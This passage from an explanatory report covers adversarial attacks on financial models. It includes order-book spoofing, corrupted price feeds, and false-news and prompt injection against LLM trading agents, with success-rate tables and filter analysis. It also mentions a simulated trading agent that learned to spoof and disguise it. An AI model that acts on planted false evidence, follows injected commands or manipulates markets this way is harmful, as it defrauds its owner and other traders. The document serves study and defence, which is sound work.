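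In the experiments, many attacks were much cheaper than this. A budget of $10 is too little to change the card type, but changing the device and email domain costs at most 30 cents. With that $10 budget, attacks on the payment data succeeded about 45% of the time, averaged over three types of model. Raising the budget to $30 increased the success rate only to 57%. Against a neural network, successful attacks earned an average of $125 each.

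On the home-loan data, the average profit was $400,000 to $600,000, but this counts the entire loan as the borrower's gain. That may be right for a borrower who plans to disappear with the money, but greatly overstates the gain for one who intends to repay.

### Training against a profit-seeking attacker

Kireev and colleagues also used these prices in adversarial training, searching only for damaging changes that the attacker could afford. To make the search fast enough, they used gradients, which required allowing partial changes of category, such as treating a device as half phone and half computer. The method therefore suits neural networks but not trees. It also gives no certificate, because the search may miss the most damaging change.

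One version gave the attacker the same budget for every record. The other set the budget to the gain minus the required profit, so the model learned to resist more expensive attacks on larger payments. The second version was generally better when the defender didn't know the attacker's aim. With it, attackers on the payment data could succeed only if they accepted less profit than the defender assumed. On the loan data, training against attackers who wanted at least $1 million cut the attack success rate by 40% without reducing ordinary accuracy.

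Training with a fixed budget could backfire. On the loan data, it did little to stop attackers who chose their targets by profit, and they profited more from one model trained with a $4,000 budget than from the undefended model. On the payment data, training with a $30 budget reduced accuracy so much that removing the three fields would have been better.

The best type of model may also depend on the data. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) used another cost-aware attack to compare neural networks with kernel machines, which classify a record by its similarity to known examples. Kernel machines were more robust on phishing and bank marketing data but less robust on census data.

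### Cheaper routes and repeated use

A bank could combine the two approaches by using dollar prices as the distance in Kantchelian and colleagues' integer program, which accepts a different price for each field. The program would then find the lowest cost of any permitted change that flips the decision. That cost is $20 for the payment above, so the bank could prove that no single attack on a $15 payment makes a profit at those prices.

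The proof holds only if attackers can't pay less than the prices it assumes. Kireev and colleagues point out that the defender therefore needs only lower bounds, not exact prices, but even these are hard to establish. They assumed that $20,000 of extra income costs an attacker $20,000, but if a lender accepts forged payslips, the attacker may be able to buy one for $200. A fall in the price of stolen cards would similarly weaken the guarantee. The calculation would still be correct for the old prices, and nothing in the model would show that they had changed.

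Kireev and colleagues also set the cost and gain separately for each record, which leaves out savings from repeated use. If the thief can make five $15 payments with the same $20 card, the total gain is $75 and the profit is $55, even though one payment alone would have lost $5. More generally, if $D$ is what the attacker pays once, $c$ is what each use costs and $n$ is the number of uses, the profit is

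$$n(g - c) - D.$$

The thief in the earlier payment example, who spent $30,000 on the search and made $250 per payment, broke even after six hours and 120 payments. If each payment also required a new $20 card, the thief would need 131 payments to make a profit. The bank would have only about half an hour more to notice the attack.

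## Trading models fed manipulated market data

Anyone with a brokerage account can add to the data that trading models use, sometimes at almost no cost, whereas a card thief risks losing a stolen card on every attempt.

### How a model reads the order book

An exchange keeps an order book for each share or contract, listing the unfilled orders to buy or sell it. Each order states the highest price the buyer will pay or the lowest price the seller will accept. It stays in the book until another trader fills it or its owner cancels it.

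Models use the waiting orders to predict where the price will go next. A simple signal is the imbalance,

$$I = \frac{V_b - V_a}{V_b + V_a},$$

where $V_b$ is the number of shares that traders are offering to buy and $V_a$ the number they are offering to sell. Fabre and Challet (2025), in *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks*, note that traders have long used this measure, calculated at the best prices, to predict the next move. If buyers and sellers each have 10,000 shares waiting, $I$ is zero. When someone adds an order to sell 5,000 more, $I$ falls to −0.2, and a model that has learned to associate excess sellers with falling prices predicts a fall. Nobody has traded, and the owner can cancel the order a moment later.

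The bank's check for impossible records can't catch this manipulation, because the attacker's order really is in the order book. The attacker's main restriction is that they can add orders but can't remove other people's.

### Spoofing and the Flash Crash

Spoofing means placing an order with the intention of cancelling it before it trades. People used it to mislead each other before anyone tried it on a neural network, and it is illegal in the United States.

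The best-known spoofer, Navinder Sarao, mainly traded the E-mini, a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index. His program kept four to six very large sell orders a few price steps away from the best price and moved them whenever the market came closer. The CFTC, the US futures regulator, gives the figures for 6 May 2010 in *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016). The orders were worth $170 million to over $200 million and made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the book. The program modified them more than 81,000 times, and only 81 contracts traded, worth roughly $4 million.

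On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, E-mini S&P 500 futures fell 5.1% in 13 minutes and rose 6.4% in the next 23, in what is now called the Flash Crash. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010) quotes the official account, which the staffs of the two US market regulators published that September. At 2:32 p.m., in an already nervous market, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 contracts worth $4.1 billion. Its program aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. Volume during the crash was nearly eight times its earlier level, so the program's target rose as the panic spread. The program relied on an input that depended on other traders' activity, and it went wrong without anybody attacking it.

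Kirilenko and colleagues found that high-frequency traders, whose programs trade within fractions of a second, made the fall worse but didn't cause it. The exchange, CME Group (2010), objected to the emphasis on the fund because the fund's 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's volume.

Sarao's part in the crash is still disputed. In the 2016 settlement, he admitted contributing to an extreme imbalance in the order book, which the regulators' preliminary report had linked to the crash. The final 2010 report explained the crash without spoofing, but that is weak evidence that spoofing was harmless. James Moser, who oversaw the futures regulator's work on the report, told Treasury & Risk (2015) that investigators had the whole order book but didn't look for spoofing.

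Three academics who studied the trades millisecond by millisecond concluded that the spoofing was real but that the crash could have happened without it, according to UC Santa Cruz's *New paper examines the details behind stock market ‘flash crash’* (2016). This seems the more likely reading, because Sarao spoofed the market repeatedly over several years without crashing it, and his program's orders that day were gone by 2:40, five minutes before the E-mini reached its low. The orders may still have weakened an already fragile market.

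### Chosen orders against neural networks

In *Adversarial Attacks on Machine Learning Systems for High-Frequency Trading*, Goldblum, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2020) used an optimisation program to choose the misleading orders. They trained models on Nasdaq data from September and October 2019. Each model takes one minute of the order book, in 6,000 snapshots, and predicts whether the price ten seconds later will be higher, lower or about the same. It reduces each snapshot to a single number, the average of the ten best buy prices and ten best sell prices, weighted by the number of shares at each price.

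The attacker can add whole shares at those twenty prices. In the basic version, the attacker knows the model completely and uses its gradient to choose orders worth up to $100,000. The table compares these orders with randomly placed orders worth more than $2 million.

| Stock | Model | Accuracy, no attack | Accuracy, random orders | Accuracy, chosen orders | Average value of chosen orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
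| Ford | Linear | 34.7% | 34.4% | 16.7% | $26,808 |
| Ford | Neural network | 36.6% | 33.1% | 7.2% | $24,055 |
| General Electric | Linear | 36.4% | 35.0% | 19.5% | $34,513 |
| General Electric | Neural network | 36.9% | 33.7% | 9.9% | $23,853 |
| Nvidia | Linear | 34.2% | 37.5% | 29.0% | $53,805 |
| Nvidia | Neural network | 35.7% | 34.4% | 27.6% | $49,556 |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time, so these models were weak, although Goldblum and colleagues say profitable ones often beat guessing by only a few points. The orders chosen to attack the Ford network amounted to 0.4% of the shares in the order book. Nvidia was harder to attack because its shares cost about $180 each, compared with $9 for Ford, and fewer of them traded, so the attacker could adjust the average only in coarse steps.

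The way these models summarise the book makes them easier to mislead. If the book holds $S$ shares at an average price $A$, adding $s$ shares at price $p$ moves the average by

$$\frac{s\,(p - A)}{S + s}.$$

An order five cents from the average therefore moves that average five times as far as an order one cent away, and is less likely to trade. So the orders that influence this model most are among the safest to place. In one example from Goldblum and colleagues, the attack put its orders near the edges of the book, as spoofers do. Giving distant orders less weight in the model would remove this advantage.

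The accuracies in the table were measured under an attack that no real attacker could carry out, because it uses the correct answer and sees the whole minute of market data before placing its first order. Someone who knew the price ten seconds ahead could trade on it instead of attacking the model.

Goldblum and colleagues therefore also tested a fixed sequence of orders, prepared on old data and replayed regardless of market conditions. The attacker didn't need to know the victim's model, because they could prepare the sequence on a substitute. For Ford stock, a sequence prepared on the linear model made the neural network give the attacker's chosen prediction in 24% of cases. A sequence prepared on the neural network did the same to a different type of network in 40% of cases. The added orders made up about 1% of the order book. These percentages count only cases that the model would otherwise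 have got right, which are about a third of all cases. Goldblum and colleagues did not test any defences.

### A corrupted price feed

*Taking Over the Stock Market* (Nehemya, Mathov and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment in which an attacker alters prices on their way from the broker to the trader's program, by intercepting the connection, hacking the broker or being the broker. The attacker places no orders, and the market itself is unaffected.

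Nehemya and colleagues trained three types of neural network on one-minute prices of S&P 500 companies. Each network reads 25 minutes of data and predicts whether the share will rise or fall over the next five. The attacker wants one small pattern $v$ that works on almost any stretch of data $x$:

$$\max_{v}\; \Pr_x\big[f(x+v) = \text{rise}\big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|v\|_2 \le \varepsilon.$$

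The researchers computed the patterns from 120 samples taken over three days in January 2018 and tested them on the following six weeks. The patterns changed prices by about 0.02%, a few cents on a $141 share. With a pattern added, the networks predicted a rise more than 92% of the time on average, while random changes of the same size made a difference of at most 2 percentage points. Before the attack, the networks had been right about two-thirds of the time. Half of the test cases were real rises, so always predicting a rise would be right only half the time, and the attack removed most of the networks' predictive value.

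A change of 0.02% is small compared with a share's price, but not compared with the price movements that these networks analyse. They work from averages and trends over five-minute periods, and a share that typically moves 1% in a day moves only about 0.1% in five minutes.

A pattern made for one network also worked on the other two, with success rates of 93–95% on IBM and Apple shares. Nehemya and colleagues think this is probably because all three networks shared the code that prepares the data. A firm that wrote its own code might be harder to attack, and firms that use the same open-source program might all fail together. The attack was weakest during a week in early February 2018, when the market fell sharply and it was harder to make the networks predict rises.

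Nehemya and colleagues gave the defender the attacker's exact pattern, a large and unrealistic advantage, and the defences still did poorly. One detector missed the altered data, and another caught more of it but raised many false alarms. They also retrained the networks with 40% of the training data altered. The share of forced predictions fell from over 90% to about 70%, but accuracy on clean data fell from almost 70% to just under 60%. Since the baseline for both figures is 50%, retraining removed roughly half of the attack's effect and slightly more than half of the networks' advantage over random guessing.

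They also suggest comparing the feeds of several brokers, which doesn't require the trader to recognise the pattern. They didn't test this, and they warn that several feeds are expensive and that unmanipulated feeds also differ because of timing. Comparing feeds wouldn't stop an attack made of real orders, because every broker would report the same orders.

### What misleading orders cost

An attacker who uses real orders risks having somebody trade with them. An order near the best price influences predictions more but is also more likely to trade. Suppose someone wants to sell $q$ dollars' worth of an asset and places misleading buy orders worth $Q$. In a simplified version of Fabre and Challet's calculation, this pays on average if

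$$q\,g > p\,Q\,k,$$

where $g$ is the gain per dollar on the real sale, $p$ the chance that the misleading orders trade, and $k$ the loss per dollar from undoing those trades.

Fabre and Challet applied their full formula to 88 million Bitcoin orders on the Coinbase exchange from four days in December 2024. They used a small neural network to predict how each order would change the price over the next second. They estimated that 31% of the large orders, those of at least $4,500, could have been used to spoof the market at a profit.

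The 31% may include honest orders, because the data don't identify traders and honest firms also place large orders away from the best price. The figure also depends on assuming that the real sale is worth only $100. The average suspicious large order was worth about $25,000. Undoing it at the assumed 0.05% fee would cost over $12, while avoiding the same fee on the real sale could save only about 5 cents. The trick would make money only if the large order traded less than about once in 250 attempts. With a larger real sale, it could make money even if the large order traded more often, so more orders would count as suspicious.

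Goldblum and colleagues account for only part of this risk. They assume that an attacker's order trades as soon as anyone trades at that price, which is cautious, and find an average cost of under $1. But the average is low because prices rise about as often as they fall. An attacker left holding $24,000 of Ford shares would gain or lose $24 on a move of 0.1%. The calculation leaves out fees. It also replays recorded data, so other traders can't react to the new orders, and it doesn't measure whether the attacker profits from the wrong predictions.

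*Adversarial trading* (Miot, 2021) simulated a market in which the other traders could react. In it, 40 investors traded with one market maker, a firm that always offers to both buy and sell and earns the difference between the two prices. The attacker saw only the public order book. They trained a substitute model that predicted the next price move with about 70% precision, worked out which changes to the order book would mislead it, and placed very small orders to imitate those changes. When the ideal change was to remove someone else's buy order, the attacker placed a sell order instead.

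Over a million rounds of trading, the attack reduced the market maker's average profit by 33%, from 177,000 to about 119,000. Random orders reduced it by 29%, so choosing the orders carefully added little. The attacker lost about 50,000 on average, nearly as much as the attack cost the market maker, and the investors benefited. The result is weak evidence about learned models because the market maker followed a fixed rule based on the imbalance. Miot did not test any defences.

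An attacker might accept such a loss to hurt a competitor, or recover it elsewhere. In Fabre and Challet's model, large Bitcoin orders also shifted the predicted price of Ether, another cryptocurrency, so a spoofer could risk a loss on Bitcoin and profit from Ether. Spoofers may also face legal penalties, but these can take years. Prosecutors alleged that Sarao made $850,000 on the day of the crash. Six years later, a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million for this and other days.

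### Two traders and a robot in Oslo

The Norwegian Supreme Court's judgment *HR-2012-00919-A* (Norges Høyesterett, 2012) confirms that two amateur day traders profited from a trading program's predictable reactions by making real trades. In late 2007 and early 2008, the traders, who didn't know each other, noticed that a robot run by the broker Timber Hill changed its prices by the same amount however many shares somebody bought. Each bought a large holding from the robot, pushed its prices up with a series of small purchases, and sold the holding back to it at the higher price.

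The traders sometimes lost money, but over 72 episodes they made about 400,000 kroner before fees. Information Age reported that one of them told a newspaper, "after acting against it a few times, you see how it behaves". The method worked only in thinly traded shares, where other people were less likely to interrupt. The exchange's surveillance system raised alarms several times, but the trades continued for months.

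A lower court convicted both traders in 2010, and an appeal court acquitted them. The Supreme Court upheld the acquittals, although it found that their trades fell within the wording of the ban on misleading signals. Timber Hill's robot followed programmed rules and, as far as the judgment shows, wasn't trained on data. A learned model would probably have a less obvious flaw, but the traders' trial-and-error method doesn't depend on how the flaw arose.

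### Random noise and learned spoofing

Later work on order-book models has concentrated on random disturbances. *StochLOB* (2026) trains them with artificial noise that includes occasional very large shocks, like those in cryptocurrency data. *StochLOB* acknowledges that this noise has no preferred direction, whereas real stress pushes the book in particular directions and affects several price levels together. An attacker deliberately places orders that do this. The Ford network's accuracy fell 3 points with $2 million of random orders and 29 points with $24,000 of orders chosen by an attacker, so resistance to noise is poor evidence of resistance to an attack.

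The attacker may also be another firm's model that nobody designed to manipulate the market. *The Agentic Regulator* (2025) describes a simulation in which a program trained only to maximise profit learned to spoof, as long as it could place and cancel orders. In another simulation, a model learned to disguise its spoofing as ordinary market making.

Fabre and Challet's method can check each order in less than 100 microseconds, fast enough to run while the market is open. It can flag an order that would be profitable for a spoofer, but an exchange would still need to know who placed it and what else they traded.

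## Trading agents that read false news

Shortly after 1 p.m. on 23 April 2013, hackers used the Associated Press's Twitter account to post a false report that two explosions at the White House had injured President Obama. The S&P 500 share index fell 0.93% in three minutes, briefly erasing $136.5 billion of value, according to Reuters' *SEC's Gallagher says agency looking into bogus AP tweet* (2013). AP staff disclosed the hack within ten minutes, as ABC News' *AP Twitter Hacked, Sends False Tweet of Explosions at White House* (2013) reported, and share prices recovered.

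The hackers needed control of an account that traders trusted, and MPR News' *Hackers compromise AP Twitter account* (2013) mentions phishing attempts on AP's network before the attack. To mislead an LLM agent, an attacker may only need to post on a site the agent reads.

Some of these agents can now trade with real money. In May 2026, the US retail broker Robinhood announced accounts in which a customer's own AI agent can trade. Bloomberg's *Robinhood Launches AI Stock Trading, Purchases on Credit Cards* (2026) reports that the agent can use only the money deposited in that account. Robinhood (2026) says more than 150,000 customers had opened one by late September. *Robinhood just rolled out trading agents to millions* (Roberts, 2026) reports that the company then announced agents inside its own app, for which customers can choose OpenAI or Anthropic models. Customers approve each order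 by default, but PYMNTS's *Robinhood Lets AI Agents Trade Without Customer Sign-Off* (2026) reports that they will also be able to let the agent trade without their approval.

### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, tested how much an attacker with only a public account could achieve against a trading agent. The attacker doesn't know which model the agent runs or what instructions its owner gave it, can't break into a news agency, and has no money to trade with. The attacker writes a short text, and the agent's software collects it along with the day's real news.

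The agent makes each decision in a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. The prompt contains a share's recent prices, some standard trend indicators, the agent's holdings and cash, the news, and an instruction to follow price trends. The model outputs "buy", "sell" or "hold" and a number of shares. Wang and Saxena chose a small model because they think retail customers would too, since a slower one could use up the few minutes in which news is worth trading on.

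Let $\pi(m, x)$ be the agent's decision when it sees market data $m$ and news $x$. The success rate of a false text $a$ is

$$\Pr\big[\pi(m, x + a) \neq \pi(m, x)\big],$$

where $x + a$ is the same news with the false text added. Any change in the action or the number of shares counts, even if the attacker wanted a different one. In 150 reruns without a false text, the decision never changed, so random variation is an unlikely explanation for the successes.

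The experiments simulated about 10,000 decisions on historical prices for 15 US stocks, but they provide less evidence than 10,000 independent decisions would. The main comparison used one trading day, and Wang and Saxena ran each combination of text and stock ten times with almost no randomness. For three of the stocks, the success rate over 250 runs was exactly 40%, as it would be if ten of the 25 false texts always worked and the other 15 never did. The 3,750 runs with false information therefore provide little more evidence than running each of the 375 combinations once.

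### Instructions and evidence

Prompt injection adds an instruction, such as a command to disregard the owner's rules, to the text a model reads. It succeeds if the model follows the instruction. Information injection instead adds false evidence to that text, and succeeds if the model acts on it as its owner intended it to act on real evidence.

| Type of attack | What the added text contains | Success rate |
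|---|---|---|
| Information injection | One false fact about the company | 79% |
| Information injection | False readings of market indicators | 65% |
| Information injection | The same conclusion from several invented sources | 62% |
| Information injection | A one-sided selection of evidence | 53% |
| Information injection | A claim that sentiment has changed, without specific facts | 51% |
| **Information injection** | **Average** | **62%** |
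| Prompt injection | A command that claims special authority | 23% |
| Prompt injection | Replacement instructions | 17% |
| Prompt injection | An attempt to get around the trading rules | 9% |
| Prompt injection | An attempt to misuse the agent's tools | 7% |
| **Prompt injection** | **Average** | **14%** |

The agent had no tools, so the tool attacks could not work as designed. Leaving them out raises the average success rate of prompt injection to 16%, which makes information injection 3.8 times as successful as prompt injection instead of 4.5 times. Wang and Saxena treat this as the more conservative comparison.

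They attribute the gap to the agent's instructions. Its owner has given it a specific job, which a stray command doesn't override, but that job includes acting on news. An agent that sells after reading a false report is doing what its owner asked. If this is right, a model could score very well on tests of resistance to prompt injection and still be easy to mislead with false news.

The 14% figure is little reassurance about prompt injection in general, because the attacks were standard ones that nobody had adapted to the agent. Prompt injection is also more dangerous for agents with payment tools, which a later section covers. In the main comparison, the software labeled every added text as adversarial. Wang and Saxena later retested 12 of their strongest false reports without the label, placing each at the top of the news, and the success rate against GPT-4o-mini rose from 34% to 60%.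 They tested this change only on false news, but the prompt injections might also have succeeded more often without the label.

The two categories also overlap slightly, because the texts with one-sided evidence instruct the agent to consider only that evidence. But these texts were among the weaker attacks, and without them the average for information injection would rise to 64%.

### What made a report convincing

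The two most successful texts were false reports of serious wrongdoing by a company's executives. Each was about 30 words long and changed the agent's decision for all 15 stocks in all ten repetitions. If each stock counts as one test, the 95% lower bound on the success rate for similar stocks is 82%, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

Small changes in wording could make such a report fail completely. In a separate experiment, one report of an executive's arrest succeeded every time. When Wang and Saxena removed either its cited source or its urgent wording, it never succeeded, though the claim was the same. Adding hedges such as "unconfirmed" cut the success rate by 60–80%. Wang and Saxena conclude that the agent responds to signs of credibility that an attacker can easily add. However, they tested each wording only five times on one stock, so the size of the effect on other stocks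 is uncertain.

The agent often ignored whether a report made sense for the company. Wang and Saxena tried false reports of 22 kinds of event on every stock. None of the 15 companies is a drug maker, yet a rumour that the US drug regulator had approved the company's product changed the agent's decision 80% of the time, and a rumour that the regulator had rejected the product changed it 71% of the time. The agent was better at checking names. A false report about one company changed its decision about another only 7% of the time.

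Success also depended on what the agent would have done without the false text. False indicator readings changed 91% of decisions when the agent was going to hold, but only 12% when it was going to buy. The prompt already contained the real indicators. When these gave no reason to trade, the false ones could supply one, but they rarely outweighed real indicators that favoured buying. False facts worked in both situations, succeeding 69% of the time when the agent was going to hold and 100% of the time when it was going to buy.

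An owner's ordinary trading preferences can affect security. In a test on five stocks, telling the agent to trade only when it was highly confident cut the average success rate of attacks from 70% to 28%. The instruction stopped every attack on the three stocks the agent would otherwise have held, but gave no protection on the two it would otherwise have bought, where 70% of attacks still succeeded.

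Success rates varied more by stock than by technique. They averaged from 34% for Microsoft to 87% for Amazon, compared with 51% to 79% across the five techniques. The planned trade again explains part of the difference between stocks, since success averaged 68% on the ten stocks the agent was going to hold and 48% on the five it was going to buy. But the agent was also going to hold Microsoft, which had the lowest rate, so something else must matter too. One trading day per stock is too little data to identify it, and the ranking may change from day to day.

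Attackers could usually choose the direction of the trade. Among the successful reports of events, 87% produced exactly the intended action. Most of the others were bad news that made the agent cancel a purchase instead of selling. Good news worked better than bad. A false report of strong earnings succeeded 71% of the time, compared with 22% for one of weak earnings. An agent that owns no shares can buy in response to good news but often has no way to act on bad news.

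The false report succeeded every time on the three stocks tested, even when Wang and Saxena added as many as 240 real-looking headlines to the feed. But those headlines were general market commentary, and none contradicted the report. They did not test what happens when the company denies the story, which is the most likely way for a real hoax to end.

### Stronger models

Wang and Saxena gave five of their strongest texts to two more capable models, on five stocks with three runs each. Two of the five texts were of the false-facts type, so the average counts that type twice.

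| Model | False fact | Changed sentiment | False indicators | Several invented sources | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

A more capable model can detect that false indicators disagree with the real ones in its prompt. But nothing else in the prompt shows whether a report that police arrested an executive overnight is true. Wang and Saxena argue that better reasoning cannot expose a false fact that contradicts nothing in the prompt. The model would need information from another source.

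GPT-4o's results fit this explanation well, but GPT-5's don't. GPT-5 resisted false facts much better than GPT-4o but was worse at resisting false indicators. It ignored the false facts on both stocks where it had planned no trade. On the other three, it changed its decision from a third of the time to every time, depending on the stock. GPT-5 may be more reluctant to open a trade on any unverified claim. That would protect it from some false reports even if it couldn't recognise them as false, but it would also make it slower to act on true ones.

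The sample is too small to settle this, since each figure for false indicators comes from one text and 15 runs. Users can't turn down GPT-5's randomness, so some of its changed decisions may have been due to chance.

The test without the adversarial label covered four models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. The false reports changed 60% of GPT-4o-mini's decisions, 70% of GPT-4.1-mini's, 72% of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite's and 46% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's. With the label, they had changed none of Claude's decisions, so a broker that tested Claude only on labelled attacks would have concluded that it was immune.

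### Analysts in a hierarchy and in debate

Many research systems divide a trading agent's work among several copies of a model, each with a different role. Wang and Saxena compared three such arrangements with the single agent, using one text of each type on eight stocks.

The arrangement that best resisted the attacks was a hierarchy. Three analysts separately assessed the company's business, its price indicators and market sentiment, a fourth model combined their reports, and a trader acted on the summary. This cut the attacks' success rate from 75% to 9%. A simple chain from a news analyst to a risk evaluator to the trader cut it to 28%. When three analysts discussed their views for two rounds before the trader decided, the attacks succeeded 74% of the time.

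The false story reached at least one intermediate report in every run, whatever the arrangement. In the hierarchy, the trader saw it in a cautious summary next to the real indicators and usually declined to act. In the debate, the analysts tended to accept the story, and the trader then saw three analysts agree. Their agreement added no evidence because they had all read the same false text.

These figures compare each arrangement with what the single agent would have done. When Wang and Saxena compared each arrangement with its own decisions on unaltered news, the figures were 10% for the hierarchy, 31% for the chain and 84% for the debate. They also tried a text tailored to the debate, which claimed that analysts had already reached a consensus, but the attacks in that test succeeded almost every time without it. They did not design an attack specifically for the hierarchy. KataGo's repairs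 also worked against the attacks researchers already had, so the hierarchy's 9% may be too low for an attacker who studies the system.

### What a filter can learn from the text

A broker could try to stop false news before it reaches the agent, which works well against some attacks. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) altered headlines in ways that readers can't see. They either replaced letters in a company's name with identical-looking Cyrillic ones, so that a model no longer linked the headline to the company, or added hidden text that made good news seem bad. Against FinBERT, a language model for financial text, the first method worked on 99% of headlines, and the second reversed the model's reading of 66%.

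A small program that changes the Cyrillic letters back to Latin ones stopped the first attack every time and took less than a tenth of a second per headline. An attacker could switch to other look-alike characters, such as a vertical bar for a lowercase L, and changing every bar into an L would damage some genuine headlines. Still, the alteration is in the text, so a filter can look for it. Even without a filter, OpenAI's o3 model matched 88% of the headlines with altered names to the right company.

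An ordinary false sentence has no such trace. A true report of an arrest and a false one can be identical word for word, so a filter that uses only the text must treat them the same. Wang and Saxena conclude that such a filter can't catch more false reports without also blocking more true ones.

A standard inequality makes this more precise. Let $F$ be the distribution of false reports, $G$ the distribution of genuine ones, and $B$ the set of texts that the filter blocks. Then

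$$F(B) - G(B) \le d(F, G).$$

The left side is the share of false reports that the filter catches minus its false-positive rate. The right side is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that $F$ and $G$ assign to the same set of texts. It is 0 if false and genuine reports have the same distribution and 1 if their distributions do not overlap.

If the attacker imitates genuine reports perfectly, so $d = 0$, and the broker accepts a false-positive rate of 5%, the filter catches at most 5% of the false reports. If the reports it catches are no more persuasive than the rest, a 62% success rate falls only to 59%. With $d = 0.3$, the filter could catch up to 35%, and the success rate would fall to 40%.

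Wang and Saxena did not measure how close real attackers come to $d = 0$. Their main evidence is the wording experiment, in which the features that made a false report effective were ones that genuine breaking news also has. Past fakes imitated genuine news less closely. An article from the University of Colorado Boulder (2025) describes research in which 88% of genuine financial articles focused on accounting, while fake ones tended to contain less verifiable information. A filter could use that difference, and it could also use general knowledge to reject a report of a drug approval for an oil company.

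But the people who wrote those fake articles may not have been trying to get past a filter, and an attacker who does try can remove such differences. *AutoRedTrader* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) tries to evade detection in its attack on an agent that trades Bitcoin. The program makes small changes to real news, such as altering a figure or the stated cause of a price move. It keeps a false version only if it stays close to the original and a detector is unlikely to recognise it as misinformation. If the detector does recognise it, the program rewrites it in a different style. A 30-word post also gives a filter much less text to analyse than an article does.

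The argument against text-only filters is therefore strong when attackers adapt and write short, plausible reports, and weaker when they are careless. It doesn't apply to a system that also uses information beyond the text.

### Counting false alarms on the right news

A filter that blocks all news has an attack success rate of zero, so a success rate means little without the false-positive rate, which is the share of genuine news the filter blocks. Two filters are comparable only when their false-positive rates are equal. Suppose one filter cuts attack success to 20% while blocking 30% of genuine reports, and another cuts it to 35% while blocking 5%. The fair test is to loosen the first until it also blocks 5%, then compare their success rates. Wang and Saxena recommend publishing the full curve of attack success rate against false-positive rate.

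A filter's measured false-positive rate also depends on which genuine news it is tested on, and a low overall rate can be misleading. Suppose 1,000 genuine items arrive in a day and one truthfully reports an executive's arrest. A filter that blocks every report of an arrest has a false-positive rate of 0.1% over the whole day but 100% on the kind of news the attacker imitates.

The same problem affects the result for the hierarchy of analysts. Wang and Saxena put its false-positive rate at about zero, but they measured this on ordinary news, which led the agent to trade in only one of the eight stocks. The test doesn't show whether the hierarchy would have acted on a true report of an arrest. Its analysts had no second source of news, so the caution that stopped it from acting on false reports might also have stopped it from acting on true ones.

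The simplest defence is for the agent to ignore sudden, unconfirmed reports, much like removing the fields that an attacker controls from a credit model. An owner who invests for years might accept this, because they lose little by it. An owner who wants an agent because it can react to news before other people do would lose more.

### Checks outside the text

Wang and Saxena suggest several checks that use other information, though they tested none of them directly. An agent could act only on statements the company has signed, look for confirmation from independent sources, or limit the size of any trade that relies on an unconfirmed report. A size limit, which the next section covers, restricts the damage even if the agent can't tell whether the report is true.

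A check on origin would have passed the 2013 tweet, because it came from the real Associated Press account. A rule requiring a second source would probably have stopped it, because nobody independently saw any explosions and the agency's staff exposed the hack within ten minutes. The sources must be independent, however, because one person can post the same story from several accounts. The texts that claimed several invented sources succeeded 62% of the time.

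Waiting for confirmation also delays the response to true news, and Wang and Saxena estimate that the profit from trading on news disappears within seconds to minutes.

Price history is another source of information that a poster doesn't control. Liu and colleagues gave their Bitcoin agent a summary of recent price movements and what followed similar periods in the past. With this summary, false news changed the agent's trade on 11 of the 60 days tested (18.33%), down from 16 (26.67%), a difference that could easily be chance. False items also fell from 69% to 42% of the news the agent retrieved, so the agent may have been no better at resisting the ones it read.

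These success rates are much lower than Wang and Saxena's, even though the attacker in *AutoRedTrader* had more access. It learned from the agent's decisions and could rewrite part of the agent's instructions, for example to make it overconfident. Without those rewritten instructions, the attack succeeded on 14 of the 60 days. The most likely reason for the lower rates is that the false stories in *AutoRedTrader* had to stay close to real ones, while Wang and Saxena's could report a disaster. The experiments also used different agents and assets, so they don't show which attack is better.

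### Changed trades and lost money

An attack that changes an agent's trades can leave the victim better or worse off, depending on how prices move afterward. Wang and Saxena simulated two months of trading in six stocks, with $10,000 of the owner's money and $10,000 of borrowed money in each account. Daily false good news made the agent hold positions of about $16,000, but the accounts ended an average of $1,309 better off than without the attack. Most of that gain came from one stock that rose sharply. Daily false bad news cost an average of $309.

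The false stories in *AutoRedTrader* reduced the agent's return only from 23.5% to 22.3%. For comparison, Liu and colleagues tried three other methods of generating false news, which raised the return to between 40% and 53%.

Rizvani and colleagues found larger losses when they simulated 14 months of trading in ten large US stocks with $1 million. Their system combined price forecasts with FinBERT's analysis of headlines, and returned 19.2% without an attack. They then reran the simulation for each stock and day with news, altering only that stock's headlines on that day. Replacing letters reduced the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, or about $37,000, and adding hidden text reduced it by an average of 3.2 points. The most damaging attack reduced the return by 17.7 points, while one attack raised it by 4.6.

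One day of altered headlines could have a surprisingly large effect a year later because, as Rizvani and colleagues explain, a changed trade alters how much money is available for all the later ones. If so, a harmless change on a single day might also move the final return by several points, and comparing its effect with the attack's would show how much of the loss the attack itself caused. The attack's effect also depended on the model. When o3 read the headlines, replacing letters typically changed the return by only half a point.

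The system remained profitable on average under attack, so its owner might never suspect anything. Memory makes this worse because an agent can keep trading on a false report long after reading it. Ren, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agent Observability in Finance*, illustrate this with an invented headline that leads an agent to buy shares two and four days after reading it. To trace such a loss, the owner needs a record of every item the agent read, where it came from, and which later decisions used it. The agent's own explanation isn't enough, since it may misstate why the agent traded. Ren and colleagues found no study of trading agents that recorded everything needed to reconstruct even one decision.

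The attacker in Wang and Saxena's experiments earns nothing, because they have no money to trade with. An attacker with money could buy shares, post false good news, and sell to the agents at a higher price. Wang and Saxena roughly estimate the gain at $10 per agent, and less for shares in large companies, whose prices are harder to move. A post costs almost nothing, but the attacker would need about 1,000 agents to read it and react to make $10,000, unless the agents' combined orders moved the price enough to draw in other traders.

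## A simulated market crash and limits placed outside the model

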